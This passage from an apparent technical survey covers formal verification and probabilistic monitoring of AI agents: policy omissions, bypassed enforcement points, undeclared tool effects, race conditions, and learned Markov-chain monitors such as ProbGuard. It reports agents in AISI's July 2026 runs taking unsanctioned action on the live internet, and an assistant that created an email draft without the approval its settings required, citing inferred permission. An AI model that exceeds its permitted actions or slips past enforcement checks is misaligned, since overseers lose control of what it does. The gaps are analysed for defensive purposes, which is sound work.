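Precision is still the right measure of how far an operator can trust a VALID mark. But if 1% of these marks are wrong, 100,000 approved answers include 1,000 errors, the same as the number of stranded passengers in AWS's argument for Greenlight. The test was also AWS's own, and it measured answers to questions, so it can't show how accurately Greenlight turns an airline's handbook into rules for tool calls.

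### A condition that nobody wrote down

Agenra's report task, in which an agent sends the public fields of a private report to Alice at most once, shows how an omission can survive a careful review. The original policy of Shivakumar and colleagues had three main requirements for a message:

- Its contents carry the label Public.
- The recipient's address is the one that a designated directory gives for Alice.
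- The agent has not used up its single permitted send.

The agent can also read unrelated content labelled Public, look up Alice's address and send her that content. The enforcement point allows this because the message is public, the address is right and it is the first send. Alice gets the wrong text, and she will never get the report because the agent has used its only send.

A search for traces that break the three requirements does not find this one, because it breaks none of them. The formal model marked the unrelated content as untrusted, which was a warning sign, but the rule on outgoing messages checked only the sensitivity label.

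Shivakumar and colleagues added a rule that the message body must come directly from Sanitize, the tool that strips private fields out of the report. The enforcement point tracks where each stored result came from, so identical text from another tool doesn't qualify.

The agent could still run Sanitize on the unrelated content and send the output. A second origin rule closed this gap by requiring the input to Sanitize to come from the tool that reads the report. With both rules, the policy rejected this trick and still allowed all six legitimate orders of the calls.

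The first fix looked complete, and an operator reading "the body must come from Sanitize" could easily have approved it. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the enforcement point can't infer a missing requirement from what the operator intended. A separate test that checked whether Alice received the right report could reveal the omission, but only if somebody had thought to write that test.

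### Helping the reviewer see what the rules do

Most operators can't check a formula by reading it, so they need another way to check the rules. *VERAFI* (2025) describes one approach, which is to store a plain-language version beside each formal rule. The operator can easily compare the plain version with the handbook, but this helps only if the plain version matches the formula. If the faulty Cedar rule is captioned "$500 or less", the reviewer will probably approve it.

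Asking a language model to explain the rules carries the same risk. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, found that language models explain access policies fluently but can't reason precisely about what those policies mean, even when working from their own explanations. Their tool, PolicySummarizer, combines finite automata with a language model that simplifies the description of the requests a policy allows. Its mean similarity score was 0.93 on policies from three cloud providers, so a summary may still be approximate.

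Concrete examples leave less room for misreading. A reviewer who sees "John requests a refund of $500: refused" can spot the faulty limit at once. Automated Reasoning checks can generate scenarios from the extracted rules, and the reviewer marks each one as possible or impossible. A reviewer who disagrees with the rules can add a note to the scenario to help correct them. The operator can save the scenarios as tests and rerun them after each change. For Agenra's original policy, a useful request would be "show me different ways in which a message can reach Alice". One of the resulting traces would show a message reaching Alice without the report being opened, which a reviewer should notice without knowing any logic.

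Greenlight's preview shows which recorded calls a proposed rule would block, so it mainly finds rules that are too strict. Agenra's original policy blocked no legitimate deliveries, so a preview would not have revealed a problem. To find rules that are too loose, the operator needs a list of bad calls that the new rules would allow. A log of ordinary work contains few bad calls, so somebody has to supply past attacks or invent examples.

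### Breaking the formal model on purpose

A checker that reports no violations may itself be faulty. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, guards against this by giving the checker formal models with deliberate faults that it must catch.

Soni's system, Antahkarana, runs agents that can propose changes to their own policies. No action may go ahead without a single-use token from a central control component. The formal model of this core has 291 reachable states, and the checker examined all of them without finding a violation. Soni then built three broken versions:

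| Deliberate fault | Length of the shortest counterexample |
|---|---|
| An action bypasses the control component | 4 steps |
| The agent acts after its supervisor has stopped it | 8 steps |
| The agent uses a token twice | 5 steps |

The checker caught all three broken versions. These checks are part of the test suite for every release, so the tests fail if a change stops the checker from finding violations. Later releases added formal models for the system's memory and for an agent that uses tools, each with 273 reachable states and its own broken versions.

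Soni, the sole author, reports tests of his own system using faults he chose. The tests show that the checker can detect those faults, but not that the list of safety properties is complete.

Operators can use the same technique to look for gaps in their properties. Suppose an engineer deletes Agenra's first origin rule and repeats the search. If the only properties are the three original requirements, the search still finds no violation, and the reviewer learns that no property depends on where the message body came from. Software could delete each rule in turn and list those whose removal causes no violation. Some will be redundant, and others will point to a missing property. This method only tests rules that someone has written, so it would not have found Agenra's omission in the original policy.

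### How well people review permissions

The most direct measurement comes from a user study by Vatsa and colleagues. In its hardest part, people reviewing changes to cloud access policies were right 39% of the time without PolicySummarizer and 93% with it. They also reported less mental effort with the tool. The harder rules for agents also depend on earlier calls, so unaided reviewers may do no better on those. The improvement suggests that much of the difficulty comes from how the policy is presented, which tools can fix.

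*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems in which users set an agent's permissions. Twelve required little effort from users, 11 used formally grounded rules and 12 enforced the rules deterministically, but none fully achieved all three. Plain-language rules are easy to write, but software has to interpret them, while exact rules require skills that most users lack. Greenlight, a later system for companies, attempts all three, and its success depends on the translation of plain-language rules into formal ones.

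Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents, most of which relied on asking the user to approve actions as they arose. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission covered. Claude had a setting called "Needs approval", but it once created an email draft without asking and, when questioned, said it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research showing that people grant too much permission when prompts overwhelm them, but did not test how well users judged the requests.

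Approving rules before deployment avoids this stream of prompts, but the operator may have to review a very long document. LoanLogics, a mortgage technology company that plans to use Greenlight, wants to check its agents against thousands of policies from lenders' investors, banks and government agencies. At three minutes a rule, one person would need 100 hours to review 2,000 rules. According to Computertrends, AWS's announcement describes creating rules in minutes or hours, while Bice declined to give a general estimate of the time and cost.

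### Approving later changes

The rules need revising as fares, tools and regulations change. Only six of the 21 systems in Michael and Roesner's review clearly let users change or revoke permissions later. Greenlight proposes updates based on recent activity, and the team reviews and approves them. If the team usually approves them without looking closely, the permissions may gradually come to match whatever the agent has been doing.

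Antahkarana can tighten its own policy without approval, but a person must approve any change that loosens it. The system also automatically closes any proposal that doesn't include a prediction of its effects. These rules let reviewers focus on the changes most likely to create a danger, although an automatic restriction can still block useful work.

It isn't always obvious whether a change loosens or tightens the policy. Agenra's widened deletion grant made the policy looser for one sequence of calls and stricter for another, so software that classifies changes this way has to compare whole sequences, not just the edited line.

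## Where the running system departs from the formal model

The solver checks the rules in a formal model, but the agent acts in the real system. Even when the operator has approved exactly the right rules, a proof about the model applies to the real system only under a condition that engineers have to establish separately.

### The transfer condition

To compare the two, engineers need a translation, here called α, from real traces into the terms of the formal model. A real payment request with a timestamp, a session key and a long reply might become "refund, AB12, $300, done". A proof that no trace of the formal model *M* violates the property φ carries over if two things hold for every real trace *r* that matters to the property:

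> α(*r*) is a trace of *M*.
>
> If *r* contains the event that the operator wants to rule out, α(*r*) violates φ.

If a real trace contained the forbidden event, its translation would be a trace of *M* that violates φ, which the proof rules out. If the proof covers only traces of up to *k* steps, this argument applies only to real traces whose translations have at most *k* steps.

A translation α that drops details can hide the forbidden event. If α leaves out the currency, a refund of £500 becomes "500" and appears to be within a limit of $500.

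The formal model may allow more than the real system does. Suppose it lets the airline's refund tool report success for a booking that doesn't exist. The solver may then return a trace in which the agent refunds that booking. An engineer might spend an hour replaying the trace before finding that it is a false alarm, because the real tool rejects the booking number.

Behaviour missing from the model is worse, because it produces false assurance and nothing prompts anyone to look for the mistake. Suppose the real refund tool resends its request whenever the payment service is slow to answer, and the service sometimes pays both times. In the formal model, one call makes one refund, so the solver proves that no booking ever receives two refunds. The passenger with the $300 refund can still get $600.

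When engineers search for a useful trace to show that a proof isn't vacuous, the risk is reversed, and extra behaviour in the model can mislead them. The solver may find a successful refund that the real tools could never complete.

Shivakumar and colleagues state the transfer condition for Agenra's solver-based analysis as a chain of inclusions, where ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right:

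> real traces ⊆ traces of the refined formula ⊆ traces of the original formula

The refined formula has extra constraints that remove impossible traces, such as one in which a tool returns a result that belongs to a different call. Adding constraints can only remove traces, so the original formula also allows every trace that the refined one allows. Showing that the refined formula still allows every trace of the running system requires evidence that the engineers have listed every result and failure the tools can produce. Engineers who are tired of false alarms have a reason to keep adding constraints, and any of these could remove a real trace.

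Some false alarms remain after the refinement because two results may each be possible but never occur together. Shivakumar and colleagues therefore replay each violation on the actual tools before reporting it. If the replay does not match the formal model, they treat the finding as inconclusive.

### Actions the formal model leaves out

The agent may be able to bypass the enforcement point. If the airline also gives it a web browser, it could open the staff booking site and issue a refund there, and the check on the refund tool would never run. The check can also fail because it is integrated incorrectly. Some agent frameworks call the enforcement point just before they run a tool, and it raises an error if the policy forbids the call. Shivakumar and colleagues warn that the check is useless if the framework logs the error and runs the tool anyway.

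A proof about the check can't reveal this kind of fault. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, makes a similar distinction. A network verifier can justify putting a check in front of an agent, but it doesn't show that any agent has used the check successfully.

A tool can also have effects that are missing from its description. The airline's cancellation tool might trigger an automatic refund in another system, so an agent allowed to cancel bookings but not to issue refunds would in practice do both. Shivakumar and colleagues tested this kind of fault by registering a batch tool without declaring all of its effects. The enforcement point correctly applied the policy to the declared effects and let through an undeclared deletion.

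A general-purpose shell is the extreme case because it can do almost anything the computer can. Suppose the property to prove is that the agent never deletes a customer's record. If the formal model lets a shell command have any effect, the solver immediately finds a violation. If the engineers instead model only the commands they expect, the proof may succeed, but the agent can still run others. It is safer to accept the failed proof and replace the shell with narrower tools.

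### Checks that go out of date

Something else may change the state between the check and the action. The enforcement point checks that booking AB12 has had no refund and approves the call. Before the payment goes through, a staff member at the airport refunds the same booking by hand. The approval was correct when it was given, but the passenger receives two refunds.

The agent's own calls can interfere with each other in the same way if it makes several at once:

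1. Call A checks AB12 and finds no earlier refund.
2. Call B checks AB12 and finds no earlier refund.
3. Call A pays $300.
4. Call B pays $300.

If the step relation *T* treats the check and the payment as one indivisible step, no trace of the formal model contains this order of events. Agenra's proofs assume one call at a time, and its software enforces this with a lock that it holds until it has processed the result. The lock wouldn't help an airline that ran two copies of the enforcement point, each with its own lock and count of refunds. The payment system would have to check for earlier refunds itself, as part of making the payment.

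Bilal and colleagues describe a related problem in network operations. After finding a correct new configuration, the operator still has to install it without causing temporary violations. Suppose an agent reroutes traffic by changing five routers. A verifier could approve the network before and after the change, yet traffic might bypass the firewall when only three routers have changed.

Data can also be out of date before the check begins. In Agenra's report task, if Alice's address changes after the look-up, the enforcement point will still approve a message to the old address. A second look-up would expose the conflict and block the message, but the original policy allows only one. Shivakumar and colleagues show that raising the look-up quota to two allows this recheck and preserves every old workflow.

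### Faults in the checker and later changes

A proof also depends on the software that produced it and on the code that connects it to the agent. Agenra's decisions come from Lean, but Python code translates the policy, passes each call to Lean and then runs the tool. If the Python code passed Lean a request for a $50 refund and then paid $500, every theorem about Lean's decision would still be true. The solver, Z3, could also make errors. Agenra checks some of the equations it gives Z3, but it doesn't independently confirm every "unsatisfiable" answer.

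An accurate formal model can become wrong when the system changes. Suppose a proof from March shows that an agent makes at most 20 refunds a day, assuming that each call to the refund tool refunds one booking. In June, the supplier updates the tool so that one call can refund a list of bookings. The proof may now limit only the number of calls, and a single call could refund 40 bookings.

Shivakumar and colleagues compared Agenra with Dyad, the app builder that had raised its agent's message quota, by running Dyad's own quota functions with stand-ins for the database and the clock. They found that Dyad returns quota when a message fails and starts a new quota after a set time, while their formal model does neither. The real system therefore allows traces that the model lacks, such as ten messages in one period and ten more in the next. Because of these differences, their certificate for the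 Dyad change covers only successful messages within one period.

### Agenra's list of premises

Shivakumar and colleagues state what remains unproved for each of Agenra's main claims. The table below restates five of them in terms of the report task.

| Claim | What must still be true |
|---|---|
| A revised policy preserves old workflows | The task starts afresh, calls run one at a time, and services give the same results under both policies |
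| The message body came from the tool that removes private fields | The software records every earlier result that a call uses, and the tool works as described |
| Every call stays within the permissions | Every call passes through the enforcement point, and the basic tests of each call are correct |
| No private data goes out unless a trusted tool has cleared it | Data sources have the right labels, and the trusted tool really removes the private parts |
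| The search finds every violation within the bound | The engineers have listed every possible tool result and reviewer action |

All five claims also depend on the Python code and on the external tools.

An operator can ask the people responsible for the system whether these premises hold. The owner of the report system can say whether the tool that strips private fields also removes a passport number typed into the comments. The developer can say whether the agent can run its own Python code. That would matter because Agenra's tamper protection works inside a single Python process and doesn't isolate arbitrary code running there.

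The list omits any premise nobody thought of. It also doesn't include estimates of how often each premise fails, so an operator can't use it to calculate the probability of harm.

### A verifier for agent skills

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, by Alfredo Metere, makes much broader claims. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent can load, with a manifest that lists the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or connecting to the internet. Metere wants a proof that a skill never goes beyond its list, and proposes three layers:

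1. A program analyses each script without running it and works out every effect the script could have. If it can't follow part of a script, it assumes that part could do anything.
2. A dispatcher passes on only those tool calls whose capability is on the list.
3. A solver searches for a session in which something in the world changes without a matching approved entry in the log.

The layers cover different gaps, because the dispatcher can't detect what a permitted script does internally and the script analysis can't predict what the language model will request.

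In Metere's worked example, a skill downloads web pages and summarises them. Its manifest listed internet access and file reading, but the analysis found that the script also wrote to a cache folder. The operator added that capability to the manifest.

#### The argument for a bound of 100 calls

The search needs a maximum length, which Metere bases on the buffer where the surrounding software collects calls. This buffer typically holds about 100 calls. Whenever the software empties it, the software compares the log with what has changed in the world. A search of up to 100 calls therefore covers any violation that fits in one buffer, and the comparison is supposed to catch longer ones.

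This works for the property Metere chose if the comparison is reliable, but it doesn't justify a bound of 100 for other properties. Suppose the airline's agent refunds AB12 on call 60 and again on call 160, with approval each time. Both refunds have matching entries in the log, so the comparison finds nothing wrong. Checking a rule against double refunds would require a longer search or one of the methods for unbounded proofs.

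The main theorem's conclusion, that every capability in a trace is on the list, is also too strong as written. Metere's definition of a trace includes requests that the dispatcher refused, and the language model can request anything, so a single refused request for an unlisted capability contradicts the theorem. The argument works if the theorem covers only calls that run.

Metere acknowledges three remaining risks. The agent can reveal sensitive information in an ordinary message, the world can change between approval and action, and someone can pressure or trick the operator into approving a harmful call. Metere also assumes that the surrounding software is correct.

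#### What the released software does

The software released with the paper differs from the methods in its proofs.

| Part | Method in the argument | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Script analysis | An analyser that never misses an effect | Text patterns that look for known commands |
| Dispatcher | A type checker that rejects bad calls before the program runs | A function that raises an error when a bad call arrives |
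| Search | The solver Z3, with a bound of 100 calls | A program that lists every trace |

The change to the dispatcher matters least, because a run-time check can block the same calls as long as nothing bypasses it. The text patterns are a more serious weakness, because Metere's theorem requires an analysis that finds every possible effect, and a pattern that looks for a standard download command can miss a download inside another library. The released scanner closes some of these gaps by treating several constructs that build code at run time as capable of any effect.

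The released search program can't reach the advertised bound of 100 calls, so nobody could use it to repeat the search of that length that Metere reports running with Z3. With three capabilities and one symbol for anything else, there are four options at each step and 4¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, traces of 100 calls. Listing them at a billion a second would take about 5 × 10⁴³ years. Metere considers eight calls with ten capabilities feasible, but a search of that size with three capabilities reaches only 13 calls.

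These gaps matter because once a skill passes all three layers, the surrounding software stops asking a person to approve the skill's irreversible actions, as long as they are on its list. Metere also says the methods "categorically" eliminate several kinds of attack if, among other conditions, the script analysis never misses an effect. The released text patterns don't meet that condition.

When the agent starts, the software analyses the scripts again and rejects the skill if the results have changed. But the search's fingerprint includes only the list of capabilities and the bound, so replacing the dispatcher would not change it.

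### OpenClaw's formal models

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people control through chat messages, has formal models of its riskiest functions. Its developers wrote them in TLA+, a language for describing systems as states and steps, and check them with a program called TLC. OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)* lists the claims, including that the agent can run a command on a connected device only if the command is on an approved list and, where the settings require it, a person has approved it. Many claims also have a deliberately broken model in which TLC is expected to find a violation.

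Later models add details the earlier ones left out. One covers requests to connect to the agent, with a limit on how many can be waiting. The limit holds if the software checks it and records the request in a single step, but if another request can arrive between the check and the record, TLC finds a trace that exceeds the limit. Other models cover chat services that deliver the same message twice.

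OpenClaw's developers say that the models don't prove the system secure in all respects and don't cover all of its code. They also warn that the code and the models may come to differ, that the results hold only for the states the TLC model checker explores, and that some claims assume the operator has set up the system correctly.

The proof that conversations stay separate covers only agents set up to separate them. By default, OpenClaw puts all the direct messages it receives into a single conversation, which suits an agent with one owner. An operator who lets many people message the same agent is expected to choose a setting that keeps their conversations apart. If an airline forgot to do this, one passenger's details could end up in another's conversation, even though the proof would still be valid.

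Outsiders can't check these results because the repository that held the models is no longer publicly available. The main project also doesn't run the checks automatically when its code changes. A mirrored copy under the project's earlier name, *clawdbot formal models*, describes a script that compares the names and groupings of tools in the real code with the models. The script could catch a renamed tool, but not a change in what the tool does.

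### Bugs in verified distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems that had machine-checked proofs. In each system, several servers cooperate to store data or process requests. The researchers found the bugs by reading the code and disrupting network and file operations. Nobody has published a comparable count of failures in verified agents.

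| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The verified protocol | 0 | None |
| The specification | 2 | A test that could never fail |
| The verification tools | 3 | The verifier could accept an incorrect program |
| The layer between the verified code and the operating system or network | 11 | The server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |

The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to program. They found none, although they found many in well-established unverified systems. This is good evidence that the proofs worked for the parts they covered.

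Several of the bugs resemble the departures described above. One system, Chapar, relied on the network to deliver each update only once, but it used a protocol that can deliver the same update twice, so an old update could overwrite a newer one. In another system, Verdi, a function generated from verified code ran out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because the proof didn't cover memory use. An enforcement point that stores an agent's whole history could have the same weakness.

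In the third system, IronFleet, the code correctly ignored duplicate requests, but the specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this guarantee. A later change to the code could still have broken applications that relied on the guarantee.

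The faulty parts contained only a few hundred lines of code, so engineers can test them intensively. The researchers' own tools for testing these parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs. For an agent, the equivalent parts are the tool descriptions, the translation of the policy and the code that connects the framework to the enforcement point. However, the study covered only three research prototypes, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed bugs in places they examined less closely, such as the operating system.

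### A Wi-Fi proof that left out a step

A proof can also miss a flaw in the design itself. When a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new encryption key. This procedure, part of the WPA2 standard, had a security proof and had been in use for 14 years when *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed that it was vulnerable. An attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, which reset the counters meant to make the encryption of each packet different.

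The proof was correct. It established that the key stays secret and that both sides are who they claim to be, and the attack contradicts neither. A report for the Black Hat security conference, also titled *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, explains that the proofs didn't model when a device should install the key. The formal model therefore had no run in which a device installed the same key twice.

*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020) presents the first formal model detailed enough to reveal the attacks. The attacks appear in the model when the countermeasures are removed, and the researchers could prove that the keys stay secret when the countermeasures are in place. Formal methods could handle the missing step once somebody had added it to the model, but people had to discover the attacks first.

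An agent's approval system could have the same gap. A proof might show that every approval is genuine and matches the call exactly, but leave out when the software marks the approval as used. If the software does this only after a successful payment, a payment that times out leaves the approval available for another attempt.

### Assumed isolation in the 2026 evaluations

AISI's July 2026 runs show how an evaluation can depend on untested assumptions about isolation. Some agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. The intended boundary around the simulated networks was part of the task's design, but nothing in the network enforced it.

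The runs weren't isolated from each other either. In a formal model of the exercise, every run would probably have started in the same clean state, but later agents reused material that an earlier agent had left on a public website. Resetting the test machines between runs couldn't have removed this material, because AISI didn't control the website.

Evaluators therefore need to test isolation in the running system rather than assume it. Before the first run, they can check which outside services the agent's environment can reach. Between runs, they can look for anything an earlier agent has left behind. They also need to monitor the runs themselves, since a correct network setting may change within hours.

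## Probabilistic models learned from observed runs

Engineers can also build a formal model from the system's observed behaviour. They record many runs of the agent, group the situations that occur into a few states, and count how often each state leads to each of the others. Software then uses these frequencies to calculate the chance that the agent reaches a bad state. The calculation is as exact as a proof, but its inputs, like red-teaming results, come from a sample.

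A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one state to the next, which depend only on the current state. A Markov decision process adds a choice of action in each state, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state.

A bounded search lets the language model make any call at any step. A Markov chain instead assigns probabilities to the calls based on how often they occurred in the recorded runs.

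### A three-state example

Suppose the airline sorts every moment of its agent's refund sessions into three states. In *Current*, the agent's latest look-up still matches the booking. In *Stale*, the booking has changed since the look-up. In *Violation*, the agent has paid a refund the passenger is no longer owed. The counts in this table are invented.

| From | Steps observed | To Current | To Stale | To Violation |
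|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 800 | 720 (90%) | 80 (10%) | 0 (0%) |
| Stale | 100 | 75 (75%) | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) |

A session starts in Current. Three paths lead to a violation within three steps:

> Current → Stale → Violation: 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.50%
>
> Current → Current → Stale → Violation: 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.45%
>
> Current → Stale → Stale → Violation: 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.10%

The total is 1.05%. For longer sessions, software calculates the chance of a violation recursively. The chance within *n* + 1 steps from a given state is the average of the chances within *n* steps from each possible next state, weighted by the probability of moving there. Over 20 steps, the chance of a violation is 10.0%.

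These figures depend heavily on the 5% estimate, which is based on five events. The Wilson interval, applied earlier to AISI's runs, gives a range of 2.2% to 11.2% for the true rate. The next table shows how the figures change when the estimate moves within that range and the chance of returning to Current is adjusted to compensate.

| Stale to Violation | Violation within 3 steps | Violation within 20 steps |
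|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 0.46% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 1.05% | 10.0% |
| 11.2% | 2.35% | 21.3% |

The same 900 recorded steps are therefore consistent with a violation in one session out of 22 or in more than one out of five. More recordings would narrow the range only slowly, because the agent is rarely in the state that matters most.

The zero in the first table is uncertain too. By the rule of three, seeing no direct step from Current to Violation in 800 steps is still consistent with a probability of 0.375% for that step. At that rate, the 20-step figure rises from 10% to 16%.

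*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents software that fits such chains to agents' runs and gives a 95% interval for every estimated probability. It also tests whether each fitted chain reproduces the observed distribution of times to success. The test rejected none of the chains for seven agent frameworks, but a test with few runs may miss a poor fit.

### ProbGuard's warnings

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned chain to warn of violations before they happen. An expert chooses yes-or-no questions about the situation, and each combination of answers is a state. For a household robot, the questions might be "Is the stove on?", "Is the robot in the kitchen?" and "Has the robot been away for too long?"

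ProbGuard then counts the steps between states in recorded runs. To avoid giving a possible step a probability of zero just because it was never observed, it can add one imaginary observation to every step that the expert considers possible. In the airline example, this would change the estimate for Current to Violation from zero to 1/803, or about 0.12%. The correction has a large effect on rarely visited states. If the agent has visited a state only three times, always moving to a safe state next, and three next states are possible, one of them unsafe, the estimated chance of moving to the unsafe one is 1/6.

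While the agent runs, ProbGuard identifies the current state and looks up the probability of staying safe from there. If that probability falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to the agent's prompt. With a higher θ, it intervenes at lower levels of risk.

#### Driving tests

The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 simulated runs, then measured the average time between ProbGuard's alarm and the violation.

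| Scenario and rule | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop at a yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| 2. Emergency stop at a red light | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 13.41 s |
| 3. No collision | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
| 4. Emergency stop at a red light | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
| 5. Emergency stop at a red light | 6.22 s | 9.33 s | 21.06 s |
| 6. No collision | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |
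| 7. Yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |
| **False alarms on safe runs** | **0%** | **75%** | **100%** |

ProbGuard raised an alarm before the violation in every scenario, but at the threshold with no false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. The longest warning was 38.66 seconds, at a threshold where ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe run. Because an alarm that goes off in every run can also give long warnings, the maximum of 15.84 seconds at θ = 0.3 is more meaningful.

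Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low because it comes from one study in narrow settings.

#### Household tests

The second set of tests did involve a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which controlled a simulated household robot, again with 30 recorded runs per task. Without ProbGuard, 40.6% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59.4% of tasks. Stopping the agent whenever its estimated chance of staying safe fell below 90% cut unsafe runs to 2.6%. Completion also fell to 10.4%, so much of the safety gain came from preventing the agent from doing its tasks.

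Adding a warning to the prompt at the same threshold worked better. Unsafe runs fell to 14.1%, and completion fell only to 47.7%. However, nothing forces the language model to act on the warning.

#### What the guarantee covers

ProbGuard's statistical guarantee concerns the gap between the estimated probability of staying safe and the true one:

> Pr(|estimated probability − true probability| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

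With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learning procedure has at least a 95% chance of producing an estimate within 10 percentage points of the truth. Wang and colleagues calculate that this guarantee requires 185 to 1,016 runs for the driving chains and 530 to about 100,000 for the household chains. They used 30 runs to see whether the warnings would be useful with little data, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the chains they tested.

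The lower sample requirement for driving depends on using raw frequencies, which treat any transition missing from the recordings as impossible. Wang and colleagues use them because the car stays in the same state for more than 99.9% of steps, and adding the imaginary observations would make the required sample impractically large.

Even with enough runs, an error of 10 percentage points could hide the whole 10% risk in the airline example. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, although Dantas and colleagues say it does. If a state has a 50% chance of staying safe, a perfectly accurate monitor with θ = 0.7 will raise an alarm there every time, even though half of those runs would have ended safely.

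The guarantee also assumes that the chosen states contain everything that affects the next step. If the airline's agent becomes more likely to make a mistake after two refused calls, a chain that doesn't record refusals will give the wrong risk no matter how many runs the engineers collect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover this kind of error.

### AgentGuard's updates during operation

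ProbGuard learns its chain before deployment and doesn't update it. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes learning a Markov decision process while the agent works. Developers define the states and actions by hand. AgentGuard records each step, updates its estimates and periodically passes the result to Storm, a program that calculates probabilities for such processes. If a probability crosses a limit, AgentGuard can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

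A decision process can give a very different answer from a chain because it leaves the agent's choices open. Suppose the airline's booking has a 10% chance of changing at each step, and an agent with a stale look-up can either check again or pay. If the agent always pays, which is the worst case, the chance of a violation within 20 steps is the chance that the booking changes within the first 19, which is 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or 86%. The chain gave 10% because it fixed the agent's rate of checking at the rate in the recordings.

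Koohestani illustrates AgentGuard with RepairAgent, which uses a language model to fix software bugs. After forming a hypothesis about a bug, the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. Koohestani proposes using the maximum probability of success to predict whether RepairAgent will fix a bug. But this maximum is calculated as if the agent made the best choice at every step, so it is an upper limit on success rather than a forecast. A forecast would need to account for the 75% and 25% frequencies, which don't affect the maximum.

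AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani reports no warning times, false alarms or missed failures. Its estimates also lag behind changes in the agent's behavior. Suppose the airline replaces its language model, and the true chance of moving from Stale to Violation rises from 5% to 20%. After 20 more steps from Stale, four of which lead to wrong refunds, the pooled estimate is (5 + 4)/(100 + 20), or 7.5%, which is still far too low. Giving recent steps more weight would correct the estimate faster but increase its sampling error.

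### Probabilistic bounded model checking

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a version of bounded model checking for agents that behave randomly. An ordinary bounded check requires every trace τ of up to *k* steps to satisfy the property φ. Their version requires only that most do, weighted by probability:

> P(τ satisfies φ, given that τ has at most *k* steps) ≥ 1 − δ

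They define this check but don't carry it out. They name PRISM, the program ProbGuard uses for its calculations, as a suitable tool, but they don't fit a chain to an agent's runs. Their experiments compare ways of generating test scenarios. Scenarios based on a structured description of an industry's rules covered 48.3% of 125 regulatory requirements, while scenarios based on user personas covered 33.1%. The paper lists probabilistic checks of deployed agents as future work. Tuan founded the company whose platform the paper describes.

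Tuan and Sanyal also say a passing result shows that the property holds "with confidence 1 − δ", which confuses confidence with probability. Their formula concerns the probability that a trace is safe, which is a fact about the agent. Confidence is how reliably a sampling procedure produces a correct claim about that probability, and it depends on the number of runs.

In the airline example, δ = 0.15 means the agent passes if at least 85% of its traces are safe. Under the fitted chain, 90% of 20-step traces are safe, so the agent passes. But if the true rate from Stale to Violation is 11.2%, only 79% of traces are safe and the agent should fail. Setting δ to 0.15 therefore doesn't give the airline 85% confidence that its decision is right. A complete claim states both the confidence level and the minimum share of safe traces, such as "with 95% confidence, at least 85% of traces are safe".

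### When the recorded runs stop being representative

PRISM and Storm can calculate the probabilities for a given chain precisely, but they can't detect when the agent stops behaving as it did in the recordings. Its behavior can shift when the operator changes the language model, the tasks change, or an attacker appears.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reconstructs state machines from agents' runs and finds that their structure depends more on the tools, tasks and prompts than on the language model. On τ²-bench, one machine could reproduce the runs of agents built on four different language models. An operator who upgrades the language model may therefore be able to keep the same states and arrows, but the probabilities on the arrows may change. In the LeanGuard trials, the number of unguarded runs in which rule-breaking calls were executed ranged from three to ten across five versions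 of Qwen that used the same tools and policies.

An attacker can change the probabilities on purpose. Suppose that every time the agent looks up a passenger's booking, she immediately accepts a replacement flight in another window. The step from Current to Stale then becomes certain. The chance of a violation rises from 1.05% to 6% within three steps, and from 10% to 43% within 20 steps. She has changed only how often the agent has a stale look-up. An adaptive attacker could also look for ways to change how the agent behaves when it has one.

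If two filters each miss 5% of messages containing personal data, as many as 5% could get past both, because the filters may miss the same messages. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate upper bounds on the probability of a policy violation that hold however the errors are correlated. The bounds still depend on each filter's error rate being accurate, and a 5% rate no longer applies if an attacker finds wording that the filter always misses.

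A learned chain is most useful for forecasting ordinary work over a short period, while the language model, tools and mix of requests stay the same. The airline could estimate how many sessions will need human attention next week, or whether refreshing look-ups more often is likely to help more than adding an approval step. It could also stop runs early when they look likely to fail. *Automata from Agent Traces* reports a monitor that flags failing runs of a coding agent before they finish.

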